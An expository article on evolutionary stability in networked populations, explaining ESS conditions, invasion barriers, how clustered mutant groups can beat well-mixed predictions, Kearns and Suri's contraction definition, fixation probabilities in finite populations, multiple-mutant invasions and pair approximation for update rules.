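# Evolutionary stability in networks when a connected group switches strategy

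## Evolutionary stability, and why one mutant can stand for all in a mixed population

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others are doing. It took shape in the 1970s as a theory of animal fighting, and economists, sociologists and philosophers later applied it to customs, technologies and norms. Its central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which, once common, does better than any rare alternative. Individuals using the established strategy are called residents, and those that have switched to the alternative, by inheritance, imitation, error or choice, are called mutants. When residents use an ESS, a few mutants among them will do worse than the residents and dwindle.

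The usual test of that claim assumes a well-mixed population, where every individual is equally likely to meet every other. Few real populations are like this. Territorial animals contest land with their neighbours, and people deal mostly with people they already know. These patterns of contact form a network, in which the members of a connected group of mutants can interact mostly with each other. The group may therefore prosper with a strategy that would fail for a single mutant.

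### Three games

In the simplest games, two individuals meet, each uses one of two strategies, and a payoff table lists what each receives. A payoff represents a contribution to reproductive success in biology, and whatever makes others want to copy a strategy in social applications.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Two cooperators earn R each, and two defectors earn P each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009) defines the game by the ordering T > R > P > S. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A common special case is the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up a payoff c to give the other player a larger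 payoff b.

The hawk-dove game reverses the order of the last two payoffs, so that T > R > S > P. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk escalates, while a dove retreats from hawks and shares with other doves. When two hawks fight, the loser is injured, which lowers its payoff by C, where C > V. Each animal therefore does best by playing the opposite of its opponent. The snowdrift game has the same structure. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each would rather the other did the shovelling, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

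In a coordination game, players do best by choosing the same strategy. Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives video formats and the side of the road people drive on as examples. Matching on one strategy may give a higher payoff than matching on the other, and this possibility is important below.

### What makes a strategy evolutionarily stable

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the ESS in 1973. Write E(X,Y) for the payoff that strategy X earns against strategy Y. In the form that Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gave the definition, a strategy A is an ESS if, for every alternative B, one of two conditions holds:

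- E(A,A) > E(B,A), or
- E(A,A) = E(B,A) and E(A,B) > E(B,B).

When mutants are rare, nearly all encounters are with residents, so whether mutants can spread usually depends on which type earns the higher payoff against residents. If those payoffs are equal, it depends on which type earns more in the rare encounters with mutants.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows why the tie needs its own condition. Two individuals who both play the first strategy earn 2 each, and individuals in any other pairing earn 1 each. If everyone plays the second strategy, nobody gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory. A single mutant playing the first strategy earns 1 like everyone else, so selection does not remove it. When a second mutant appears and the two meet, they earn 2 each, and their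 strategy starts to spread.

Defection is the only ESS in the prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, each strategy is an ESS once it is common. In hawk-dove, neither pure strategy is an ESS, since each can invade the other, and a well-mixed population settles at a share V/C of hawks. Maynard Smith already noted that a game may have several ESSs and that the population's starting composition then determines which one it reaches, so stability in this sense is local.

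Evolutionary stability is local, and the invasion barrier measures how much disturbance a strategy can take. If mutants playing B make up a share x of a well-mixed population whose residents play A, a resident earns (1 − x)E(A,A) + xE(A,B) on average and a mutant earns (1 − x)E(B,A) + xE(B,B). The invasion barrier is the share of mutants below which residents earn more than mutants. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, Hofbauer and colleagues proved in 1979 that a strategy is an ESS exactly when a single barrier above zero works against every alternative strategy.

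The example used from here on is a coordination game from Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008), in *Evolutionary stability on graphs*. Each entry is what the strategy on the left earns:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

Let A be the resident strategy. Both A and B are ESSs, since 2 > 1 and 3 > 0 respectively, but a population of B players would have higher payoffs. The well-mixed theory predicts that a population of A players will nevertheless stay with the poorer convention unless a large disturbance dislodges it.

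At a mutant share x, residents earn 2(1 − x) and mutants earn 1 + 2x. With 10% mutants, residents earn 1.8 and mutants earn 1.2. Both earn 1.5 at x = 1/4, so the invasion barrier is 25%. Above that share, mutants earn more than residents and keep growing in number.

### Why it does not matter who switches

Suppose that nine individuals in a well-mixed population of a million switch to B. It makes no difference which nine, because each meets the same mixture of opponents as everybody else and so earns slightly more than 1. In Szabó and Fáth's formulation, an individual in such a population earns what it would earn against a single representative opponent who plays the population's average strategy, and this opponent is the same for all mutants.

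Kearns and Suri (2006) explain in *Networks Preserving Evolutionary Equilibria and the Power of Randomization* that, in a mixed population, any two sets of mutants that make up the same share of the population fare equally well. If one mutant in a set dies out, all of them do.

If a single mutant in a large population does worse than the residents, so does any small enough group of mutants. In the example, the residents' advantage when mutants have share x is 2(1 − x) − (1 + 2x) = 1 − 4x. This falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to zero at the barrier, x = 1/4. A single mutant corresponds to x ≈ 0, where it loses, and every group smaller than a quarter of the population loses too. The same reasoning works for any two-strategy table because the advantage is always linear in x, so if it is positive at x = 0, it stays positive for small enough x. Testing a single mutant is inconclusive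 only when it ties with the residents.

A finite population needs a small correction, because no individual meets itself. With nine mutants in a population of 100, a mutant has eight mutants among its 99 possible partners, and a resident has nine. The correction shifts the barrier slightly, but it still doesn't matter which nine individuals are mutants.

Starting from one mutant also makes biological sense if mutations are rare enough that a new type has either taken over or vanished before the next one appears. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, accept this reasoning but list ways a population can start with several mutants. Several may migrate in together, an environmental mutagen may strike many individuals at once, or somebody may deliberately introduce the new strategy into a social network. Even a process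 that begins with one mutant passes through states with many before the mutants take over, and these mutants tend to be neighbours when offspring settle next to their parents.

### How a network breaks the symmetry

A network consists of individuals and the links between them. Two linked individuals are neighbours, and an individual's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. The well-mixed population is the special case in which everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. Other networks are sparse, such as a large square grid where each individual interacts only with the four next to it.

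Let each individual's payoff be the average over its neighbours. In the example, a mutant with a share q of mutants among its neighbours earns 1 + 2q, and a resident with a share r earns 2(1 − r). In a large well-mixed population, q and r both equal x, so the payoffs are the same as in the earlier calculation. On the grid, q and r can be far from x and can differ from one individual to the next.

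Now put the nine mutants on the grid in two ways. Scattered far apart, each has only resident neighbours and earns 1, just as in the mixed population. Packed into a 3×3 block, they earn much more:

| Individual | Mutants among its 4 neighbours | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lone mutant | 0 | 1 |
| Mutant at the centre of the block | 4 | 3 |
| Mutant in the middle of an edge | 3 | 2.5 |
| Mutant at a corner | 2 | 2 |
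| Resident touching the block | 1 | 1.5 |
| Distant resident | 0 | 2 |

The block averages about 2.33 per mutant, more than any resident earns. Every mutant earns more than every resident it touches, and even the corner mutants earn as much as residents far away. In a population of a million, these nine mutants are 0.0009% of the total, while the well-mixed barrier would require 250,000. Enlarging the grid can make that share arbitrarily small without changing any payoff in the table, so a barrier expressed as a share of the whole population does not constrain this group.

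Neither of Kearns and Suri's symmetries holds here. Two sets of nine mutants fare differently, and within the block the mutant at the centre earns 50% more than one at a corner, so we can't infer from one mutant how the rest will fare. In most networks, switching one individual's strategy is a weak test anyway, though Luthi, Pestelacci and Tomassini (2007), in *Evolutionary Dilemmas in a Social Network*, make an exception for networks in which a few individuals have very many links.

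On a network, mutants can benefit from lowering the payoffs of the residents they compete with, as well as from helping each other. A resident who touches the block earns 0 on that link, so its payoff drops from 2 to 1.5. A lone mutant lowers its four neighbours' payoffs by the same amount, but it earns only 1, which is still less than they do. Ohtsuki and Nowak cite this effect in explaining why A, an ESS in the well-mixed population, is not one on networks where everyone has three neighbours.

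Clustering helps the mutants here because B earns 3 against itself and only 1 against A, but it does not help every mutant. When defectors invade a population of cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector is surrounded by cooperators and earns T, the best payoff in the table, while one in the middle of a block of defectors earns only P. The connected group is the main concern when mutants do well with each other and badly with residents, which is typical when a better convention invades a population that follows a worse one.

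Recent work supports this for conventions. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, analysed a coordination game with three strategies on random networks of equal degree, with ten mutants in populations of up to 200. Each strategy is an ESS in the infinite well-mixed theory, but below a critical degree, only the strategy that earns most against itself remained stable. They plausibly interpret this as a cluster of mutants overturning a convention, but the cluster is not part of their model, because their equations start from the number of mutants of each type and don't specify their positions. The 3×3 block differs in that it tests mutants put in chosen places.

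### Counting payoffs and changing strategies

The grid example uses average payoffs, one of two common ways to measure how well an individual does. The accumulated payoff is the sum of what an individual earns from all its neighbours, and the average payoff is that sum divided by the individual's degree. When everyone has the same degree, the two differ only by a constant factor, which is four on the grid, so they rank individuals identically.

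When degrees are unequal, accumulated and average payoffs can give very different results. Among residents only, an individual with ten neighbours accumulates 20 and one with two neighbours accumulates 4, though both average 2. Subtracting 3 from every entry in the payoff table doesn't help either strategy relative to the other, and it leaves the ESSs and the barrier unchanged. But the accumulated payoffs become −10 and −2, so the well-connected individual now has the lower payoff instead of the higher. Luthi and colleagues showed in their 2009 paper that accumulated payoffs have this defect in general, making the outcome on networks of unequal degree depend on an arbitrary zero point.

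Average payoffs avoid the problem, and they make sense if links take resources to maintain or if an individual with many partners spends less time on each. But they also remove the advantage of having many partners, which may be the effect a modeller wanted to study. Luthi and colleagues proposed a third measure meant to keep that advantage without the arbitrariness. A claim about stability in an uneven network therefore needs to specify how payoffs are counted.

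Payoffs matter only through what they do to strategies. Many models first turn an individual's payoff P into fitness, F = 1 − w + wP, where w is the strength of selection. Weak selection means that w is small, so that the game changes reproductive or imitation success only slightly. An update rule then determines who changes strategy. Six rules come up in the studies that follow:

- Birth-death: an individual drawn with probability proportional to fitness reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
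- Death-birth: a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness.
- Imitation in proportion to fitness: a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to its own fitness and theirs.
- Imitate-the-best: an individual takes the strategy of whoever earned most in its neighbourhood, itself included.
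- Pairwise imitation, or the discrete replicator rule: an individual picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference.
- Best response: an individual adopts whichever strategy would earn it the most against its neighbours' current strategies.

*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* interprets death-birth updating, despite its biological name, as social learning: a random individual decides to reconsider its strategy and chooses among its neighbours' strategies according to how well they are doing. The order of birth and death matters, but so does which of the two depends on fitness. According to *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, a rule with random births and fitness-dependent deaths favours a strategy under the same condition as ordinary death-birth updating.

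There is a larger difference between best response and the other five. Copying and reproduction can only spread strategies that somebody already uses. Best response can bring back a strategy that has disappeared, but it requires the individual to know the payoff table and see what the neighbours are doing.

The same payoffs can lead to different outcomes under these rules. A resident touching the middle of one edge of the 3×3 block earns 1.5, and the mutant beside it earns 2.5. Under pairwise imitation, with average payoffs and the difference divided by 3, the range of the payoff table, the resident copies that mutant with probability 1/3 when it picks it for comparison. Under best response, the resident has no reason to switch, because one of its four neighbours is a mutant, and at 25% mutants A and B both earn 1.5.

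## Stating what counts as stable against a group

In a well-mixed population, the meaning of failure for a small group of mutants is clear enough, because they all decline together. Kearns and Suri point out that on a network, the same claim involves choices that the well-mixed model hides. A definition has to specify how large the group is, who picks its members, whether they are connected, and whether failing means earning less than residents, shrinking in number, or never taking over. The same strategy on the same network can be stable or unstable depending on these choices.

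### Choosing the group

A small group can mean a fixed number of mutants or a fixed share of the population. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, defined a strategy as stable if no finite number of mutants can invade it once the population is large enough. Kearns and Suri instead used a share, which may be tiny but must stay constant as the population grows.

Neill's criterion is for well-mixed populations. If we apply it to the grid, A fails it, because the 3×3 block of B players does equally well on a grid of any size. Kearns and Suri don't count nine mutants on an ever larger grid, because they wanted to exclude invasions that survive only by being a vanishing fraction of the population. But copies of the block can make up a constant share. With one block in every 100×100 square, mutants are 0.09% of the population, and none of them has a resident neighbour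 who earns more.

The number of mutants can matter even without a network. In one of Neill's examples, residents earn 2 against each other and 0 against mutants, while mutants earn 2 against residents and −1 against each other. The resident strategy is an ESS because both types earn the same against residents, and residents do better against mutants. In a finite population, however, a lone mutant earns slightly more than the residents, because it meets only residents while they sometimes meet the mutant and earn 0. The mutants' advantage disappears once there are three of them, whatever the size of the population.

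The mutants in the group can be placed at random or by an adversary, an imaginary opponent who puts them wherever they will do the most damage. Random placement is a reasonable model of independent errors or mutations, and adversarial placement gives a worst case. Groups that grow from a single ancestor are somewhere in between, because their members end up close together but nobody optimises their position.

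It is tempting to assume that the worst case is always a connected group. Xiao and Wu (2019), in *Close spatial arrangement of mutants favors and disfavors fixation*, tested this without any game, giving each type a fixed fitness. They put two mutants on a ring of six individuals and calculated the fixation probability, the chance that the mutant strategy ends up taking over the whole population. Their formulas for death-birth updating give these values:

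| Mutant fitness relative to residents | Mutants adjacent | One resident between them | On opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.9% | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 8.4% | 8.6% |

Being adjacent helps advantageous mutants and hurts disadvantageous ones. Under birth-death updating on a ring, however, the mutants' positions make no difference. Whether the group is connected and which update rule applies are therefore separate choices, and a claim of stability should state both.

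### What failure means

A mutant group fails in the weakest sense if it earns less than the residents at the moment of the test. This is easy to calculate without an update rule, but it doesn't show what happens next. Determining whether the group shrinks requires an update rule, because its size must be tracked over time. Simulation studies often use a stricter criterion, that the mutants disappear. For example, *Distributed Adaptive Networks* (2012) verifies a strategy's stability by seeding a 10×10 grid with a few mutants and showing that they vanish.

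Mutants can also fail to replace the residents without disappearing. Neill's mutants increase to about three and stay there. Neill thinks such survivors matter because they can still be present when another new strategy arrives, but someone who only wants to know whether a convention will last may not care about them.

### Kearns and Suri's definition

Kearns and Suri's definition is about payoffs at a single moment. They consider a sequence of networks with a growing number of individuals, n, because a share can only be "constant" if the population changes size. They use average payoffs. A set of individuals plays the mutant strategy B and everyone else plays A. The definition then has two parts:

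- A set of mutants *contracts* if, for large enough n, all but a negligible part of its members have at least one resident neighbour who earns more than they do. "Negligible" means that the number of exceptions divided by n goes to zero.
- A is an ESS on this sequence of networks if, for every alternative B, there is a threshold above zero such that every set of mutants contracts when its share of the population stays below the threshold and above some positive constant.

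When everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, this condition reduces to the ordinary ESS condition. All residents then have the same payoff, and so do all mutants, so if one mutant has a resident neighbour with a higher payoff, every mutant does.

The definition of "contracts" contains no update rule, although the word suggests movement. Under pairwise imitation, a mutant may copy a resident neighbour that has a higher payoff, so nearly every mutant in a set that contracts could switch back. But residents may be copying mutants with higher payoffs at the same time, and the definition does not count those residents.

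### When the well-mixed verdict carries over

Kearns and Suri's two main theorems hold for every symmetric two-player game. Under both, a strategy is an ESS on the network if and only if it is an ESS in the well-mixed population.

In the first theorem, the network is random and an adversary picks the mutants. Each pair of individuals is linked independently with probability p. This probability may fall as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᶜ for some constant c below 1, so the average degree grows at least as fast as n¹⁻ᶜ. With probability approaching 1, every ESS of the game is then an ESS on the network.

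The adversary fails because neighbourhoods in such a network hardly overlap. Suppose a million individuals have about 1,000 neighbours each and the adversary has 100,000 mutants to place. Completely surrounding one individual takes about 1,000 mutants, and most of them don't help surround the next, because two individuals share only one neighbour on average. The adversary can therefore surround only about a hundred individuals. On a square grid, by contrast, a 100×100 block of 10,000 mutants surrounds 9,604 of its own members.

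All but a negligible number of individuals have close to the population's share of mutants among their neighbours, so their payoffs are close to those in a well-mixed population. In the coordination game with 10% mutants, those payoffs are 1.8 for a resident and 1.2 for a mutant. Kearns and Suri then prove that nearly everyone has at least one resident neighbour whose payoff is typical in this sense. Nearly every mutant therefore has a resident neighbour with a higher payoff, and the set of mutants contracts.

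This result is proved only for very large populations. If p = 1/√n, the proof's bound on the number of individuals with unusual payoffs is larger than the whole population until n reaches nearly 300 million, even at the loosest tolerance the proof allows. The conclusion may well hold in much smaller networks.

The second theorem makes the mutants random instead of the network. The network can have any structure, including many tight clusters, as long as its smallest degree grows at least as fast as some positive power of n. Each individual independently becomes a mutant with the same small probability. With probability approaching 1, every resident then earns more than every mutant, which is a stronger result than contraction.

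An individual with d neighbours has d independent chances of a mutant neighbour, so by the law of large numbers, when d is large, the share of mutants among its neighbours is close to the population average. The probability of a given deviation falls exponentially with d, fast enough that all n individuals are likely to be close to the average at once. In a population of a million with 1,000 neighbours each and 10% mutants, practically everyone has between 5% and 15% mutants among their neighbours. In the coordination game, residents then earn at least 1.7 and mutants at most 1.3.

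This works only if the degree grows. On a grid where 10% of the nodes, chosen at random, are mutants, one mutant in 10,000 has only mutant neighbours. That proportion stays the same as the grid grows, so the exceptions are never negligible in the sense of the definition.

Kearns and Suri also replaced the condition on the smallest degree with one on the total number of links, which must grow at least as fast as n¹⁺ᵞ for some constant γ above zero. Such a network has many links between well-connected individuals, and when mutants are chosen at random, at least one of these links will almost certainly join a typical resident to a typical mutant. This proves only that some mutant has a resident neighbour with a higher payoff. It rules out an invasion in which nothing changes, but not groups that survive by moving through the network, which Kearns and Suri compare to the "gliders" in Conway's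 Game of Life.

### Why "nearly all" cannot become "all"

The definition allows some mutants to have no resident neighbour with a higher payoff. Kearns and Suri show that if it required every mutant to have one, the results would fail for some games, including the coordination game used here.

On a random network, the adversary only has to protect one mutant. It turns all but one of that mutant's neighbours into mutants and surrounds the remaining resident with other residents as far as possible. If the mutant has many neighbours, its payoff is close to 3. Its only resident neighbour gets at most 2, so no resident neighbour has a higher payoff than the mutant.

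Random mutants can also escape if parts of the network are sparse. In Kearns and Suri's second counterexample, a quarter of the population forms a core whose members are all linked to one another, and each core member has a tail of three more individuals attached. The network has many links, but the tails are sparse. Call the individuals along one tail u, v, w and x, with u in the core. If u and w are mutants while v and x are residents, w meets only residents and earns 1 in the coordination game, while v and x meet only mutants and earn 0. With 10% random mutants, this happens in 0.81% of the tails, or about 2,000 times in a population of a million.

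The same counterexamples apply to a stricter comparison, in which the highest resident payoff near each mutant must exceed the highest mutant payoff there. This comparison is closer to imitate-the-best updating.

So a general guarantee has to allow some exceptions. This would be harmless if a few leftover mutants always died out, but the 3×3 block suggests that they might not on a sparse network. A surviving cluster can be a negligible share of the population when stability is tested and still be large enough to grow.

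### The ring, where the definition stops working

On a sparse network, the definition can fail for the more basic reason that most mutants may have no resident neighbours. In a contiguous block of 100 mutants on a ring of 10,000 individuals, only the two at the ends have a resident neighbour, so the other 98 cannot have one with a higher payoff. If the ring grows and the block remains 1% of the population, nearly all its members are still exceptions. The block therefore never contracts, whatever the payoffs, and no strategy can be an ESS on a ring under this definition.

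The square grid has the same problem. In a 100×100 block, only the 396 mutants around the edge have resident neighbours, and this proportion falls as the block grows. Kearns and Suri recognised the danger in general terms, and required the number of links to grow faster than the population because, with fewer links, large sets of mutants might survive by having no contact with residents.

The result can be misleading in the coordination game. Suppose a block of mutants playing B sits among residents playing A on the ring. The mutant at each end of the block has one neighbour of each type and earns 2, while the resident beside it earns 1. Under pairwise imitation, residents at the boundary can copy mutants but not the reverse, so the block grows until it takes over.

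If the roles are reversed, with a block of A players among B players, the mutant at each end earns 1 and the resident beside it earns 2, so the block shrinks from both ends until it is gone. Under Kearns and Suri's test, the block does not count as contracting in either case, although the mutants overrun one population and disappear from the other.

These cases differ in the direction the boundary moves. A test for sparse networks therefore has to specify an update rule and follow the boundary over time. This is fairly easy on a ring, because a single block stays a single block under reproduction or copying, so its length describes the whole state of the population.

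In *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs*, Pecho, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) used this simplification for birth-death updating with "replacers", individuals whose offspring always displace a neighbour of the other type if there is one. Mutants reproduce at r times the residents' rate. While there are at least two individuals of each type, the block is r times as likely to gain a member as to lose one. On a large ring, a single mutant with r = 1.5 takes over about 20% of the time. If r is below 1, a mutant's chance of taking over falls exponentially with the size of the ring.

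Their results on other networks support the division between dense and sparse. If everyone has at least D neighbours, a single mutant takes over with probability at most 1/(1 + 1/r)ᴰ. For r = 1.5 and D = 20, this is about one in 27,000. When degrees are low, the details of the network matter. Two networks each had 100 individuals with four neighbours apiece, again with r = 1.5. The mutant took over less than 0.2% of the time on a square grid but more than 7% of the time on a chain of tightly linked clumps. These mutants have fixed reproductive rates instead of game payoffs, so the numbers don't apply to conventions. Still, the results are good evidence that degree alone does not determine whether a sparse population is stable.

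### Taking over a finite population

Stability sometimes depends on whether mutants can replace all the residents. In a finite population without new mutations, one type eventually takes over, and a mutant strategy can do so by chance even when selection is against it. If the game has no effect on reproduction, each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population, so a single mutant takes over with probability 1/N.

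Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, used this neutral chance as the standard of comparison. They studied a well-mixed population with birth-death updating. A resident strategy A is evolutionarily stable for population size N, written ESS_N, if it meets two conditions, here under the names that Dubey and Chakraborty use:

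- *Invasion resistance*: a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents. This means (N − 1)E(B,A) < E(A,B) + (N − 2)E(A,A).
- *Replacement resistance*: a single mutant takes over with probability below 1/N. Under weak selection, this means (N − 2)E(B,B) + (2N − 1)E(B,A) < (N + 1)E(A,B) + (2N − 4)E(A,A).

In the coordination game with A players as residents, the first condition becomes N − 1 < 2N − 4, which holds in any population of more than three. The second becomes 5N − 7 < 4N − 8, which never holds, so A resists invasion but not replacement. With B players as residents, both conditions hold at every population size. Both conventions are stable under the ordinary theory, but only B, the better one, is stable under this criterion, even without a network.

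In large populations, replacement resistance under weak selection requires an invasion barrier above 1/3, and A's barrier is only 1/4. The number 1/3 comes from the formula for the fixation probability,

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ),

where fᵢ and gᵢ are the fitnesses of mutants and residents when there are i mutants, the product runs from i = 1 to k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Under weak selection, the residents' advantage at each i enters the sum N − i times. The average mutant share with those weights is about 1/3, and because the advantage is linear in the share, all that matters is who is ahead at that point. In the example, the residents' advantage is 1 − 4x, which is negative at x = 1/3.

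A is not easy to replace. With N = 100 and w = 0.01, the formula gives a single B mutant a 1.13% chance of taking over, compared with the neutral 1%. At N = 10,000 with the same w, the chance is about three in a billion, far below the neutral 0.01%. The weak-selection condition applies only when w is small enough for the given population size. Nowak and colleagues show that if w stays fixed while the population grows, the chance of replacing a strategy that is strictly the best reply to itself goes to zero.

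A strategy can meet either the finite criterion or the ordinary ESS condition without meeting the other. In one example from Nowak and colleagues, the first of two strategies strictly dominates the second, so it is the only ordinary ESS. In populations of up to 17, however, only the dominated strategy is an ESS_N. Both strategies are ESS_N in populations of 18 to 21, and only the dominant one is in populations of 22 or more. The dominated strategy can win in small populations because an individual's success depends on what its few competitors earn from it as well as on what it earns from them.

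Earlier explanations of how cooperation gets started needed several cooperators to appear together, or in a spatial cluster, to overcome the invasion barrier. Nowak and colleagues showed that a single cooperator can overcome it by chance if it uses a reciprocal strategy such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. With typical prisoner's dilemma payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), weak selection favours tit-for-tat replacing constant defection in a large population if the game lasts more than three rounds on average. In a population of four, the average must be more than 6.75 rounds.

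For a group of m mutants, the neutral comparison becomes m/N on a network where every node has the same degree. This is why the neutral row of Xiao and Wu's table has 33.3%. Dubey and Chakraborty extend the two conditions to networks of this kind. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* instead compares the probability that one mutant replaces the residents with the probability of the reverse takeover. If mutations are rare, these two probabilities determine how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

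### Two kinds of mutant at once

So far all the mutants have used the same strategy. An established convention that resists each of two alternatives alone may not resist both at once. In another of Neill's examples, residents earn 2 against each other and 4 against either mutant type. Each mutant type earns 2 against residents and 3 against itself, so it loses when it arrives alone. But the two types earn 1,000 against each other, and together they displace the residents.

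A single mutant that randomises can have the same effect. *Optimization-Based Algorithm for Evolutionarily Stable Strategies against Pure Mutations* (2018) gives a game in which a strategy resists mutants that play only B or only C but does worse than a mutant that plays each half the time. A claim of stability should therefore specify whether mutants may mix strategies.

Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju (2012), in *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations*, worked out the general theory for well-mixed populations. They start with a game in which players earn −1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Its only ESS is to choose each action half the time. If two mutant types arrive in equal numbers, one choosing the first action a quarter of the time and the other three quarters, their deviations cancel and the population's average behaviour does not change. Everyone then earns −1/2,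 so the residents have no advantage with which to push the mutants out.

Ghatak and colleagues proved that a strategy that is stable against any two mutant types is stable against any number of them, because all but one can be combined into an average mutant. They also proved that only pure strategies can be stable in this sense. A mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, so it cannot beat all of them when they are present as mutants. The hawk-dove game therefore has no such stable strategy.

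In games with two strategies, every pure ESS passes. Ghatak and colleagues suspected that this fails with three or more, but had neither a proof nor a counterexample. The following game is a counterexample:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A is an ESS. A mutant that ever plays C earns less than 0 against A, and one that mixes only A and B ties against A but earns less than 0 against itself. But if 1% of the population plays B and 2% plays C, B players earn 0.01 and A players earn 0. B does well only while C is present, and C players earn far less than the others, so A may still recover. A has therefore failed if failure means earning less now, but perhaps not if it means disappearing later.

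In a well-mixed population, a resident strategy is safe from any small enough mixture of mutants if it does strictly better against itself than any alternative does against it. On a network, two mutant types that do well together can be neighbours, so even this advantage may not protect the residents.

### Matching the question to a test

The test should follow from what someone wants to know about the population:

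| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Can independent, scattered mutants spread? | With many neighbours each, compare payoffs with random mutants. On sparse networks, calculate how selection changes their numbers. |
| Can any placement of a small share of mutants survive on a dense random network? | Use Kearns and Suri's contraction test. |
| Will a particular connected group grow on a sparse network? | Choose an update rule and follow the group's boundary. |
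| How small can a successful group be? | Search for the smallest cluster whose boundary moves outwards. |
| Will m mutants take over a finite population? | Calculate the fixation probability and compare it with the neutral chance, m/N for equal degrees. |
| Can several alternatives succeed together? | Introduce them at the same time, including as neighbours. |
| Does a population too complicated to analyse recover from a group? | Switch a connected set in a simulation, with the meaning of recovery fixed in advance. |

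## Testing against rare mutants scattered over the network

Even if mutants start far apart on a sparse network, many have mutant neighbours after a few generations, because offspring settle next to their parents and individuals copy their neighbours. Testing stability against scattered mutants therefore requires calculating how often mutants are neighbours before comparing payoffs. Ohtsuki and Nowak did this in 2008 for networks where everyone has the same degree k, with k at least 3. They derived a separate stability condition for each of three update rules: birth-death, death-birth and imitation in proportion to fitness ("imitation" for short).

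The test starts with a very large population of residents playing A, in which a small share of individuals, chosen at random, switch to B. Each individual adds up its payoffs from all k neighbours, and selection is weak. A is stable if the share of B players then falls.

### Pair approximation and the adjusted payoff table

An exact description of the population would list every individual's strategy. Pair approximation, a method from population biology, tracks only the share of the population playing each strategy and the share of each strategy among the neighbours of A players and of B players. It estimates everything else from these shares. It assumes that an individual's strategy depends on its neighbour's strategy but, once the neighbour's strategy is known, gives no further information about the neighbour's other neighbours.

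Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) explain in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* that under weak selection, the share of mutants in the population changes much more slowly than the makeup of neighbourhoods. The share changes only because of payoffs, at a rate proportional to the strength of selection, w, while neighbourhoods change with every birth and death, even if the game has no effect. So the neighbourhoods settle first, as they would without selection, and selection then acts slowly on the settled pattern.

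Let q be the share of mutants among a mutant's neighbours. While mutants are rare, q changes at a rate proportional to

1 − kq + (k − 1)q² = (1 − q)(1 − (k − 1)q).

For scattered mutants, q starts near zero and rises to 1/(k − 1). A mutant then has k/(k − 1) mutant neighbours on average, which is 1.5 out of three when k = 3 and 1.33 out of four when k = 4. On a ring, where k = 2, the formula gives q = 1 because mutants there form solid blocks. The rest of the method fails in that case, so it requires k of at least 3.

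Averaging over these neighbourhoods gives an equation for the share of each strategy. It turns out to be the replicator equation, the standard equation for a large well-mixed population, in which a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to its payoff advantage over the average. The network changes only the payoff table:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | E(A,A) | E(A,B) + h |
| B | E(B,A) − h | E(B,B) |

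The adjustment h depends on the update rule:

- Birth-death: h = [E(A,A) − E(B,B) + E(A,B) − E(B,A)] / (k − 2)
- Death-birth: h = [(k + 1)(E(A,A) − E(B,B)) + E(A,B) − E(B,A)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)]
- Imitation: h = [(k + 3)(E(A,A) − E(B,B)) + 3(E(A,B) − E(B,A))] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)]

The difference E(A,A) − E(B,B) matters because individuals tend to have neighbours of their own type. E(A,B) − E(B,A) also matters because individuals compete with those they play against, so an individual benefits when its own payoff is high and its rival's is low. Birth-death updating weights the two differences equally, while death-birth updating gives the first k + 1 times the weight of the second.

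Rare mutants decline if A earns more than B against A in the adjusted table, that is, if E(A,A) > E(B,A) − h. Written out, A is stable under

- birth-death updating if (k − 1)E(A,A) + E(A,B) > (k − 1)E(B,A) + E(B,B),
- death-birth updating if (k² − 1)E(A,A) + E(A,B) > (k² − k − 1)E(B,A) + (k + 1)E(B,B),
- imitation if (k² + 2k − 3)E(A,A) + 3E(A,B) > (k² + k − 3)E(B,A) + (k + 3)E(B,B).

As k grows, all three approach the well-mixed condition E(A,A) > E(B,A). In a well-mixed population, the payoffs against mutants matter only when E(A,A) = E(B,A), but on a sparse network they can determine the result. The birth-death condition also applies to a softened form of pairwise imitation, in which an individual is more likely to copy a neighbour who earned more but may also copy one who earned less.

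### A line of mutants and its tip

A simpler argument gives the same conditions. Once the neighbourhoods have settled, a mutant with one neighbour already specified has on average one mutant among its other k − 1 neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak therefore picture the mutants as a line that starts at a tip and extends indefinitely through a population of residents. If the tip is more likely to retreat than to advance, A is stable. The line represents an average, since real clusters are irregular and many mutants have no mutant neighbours.

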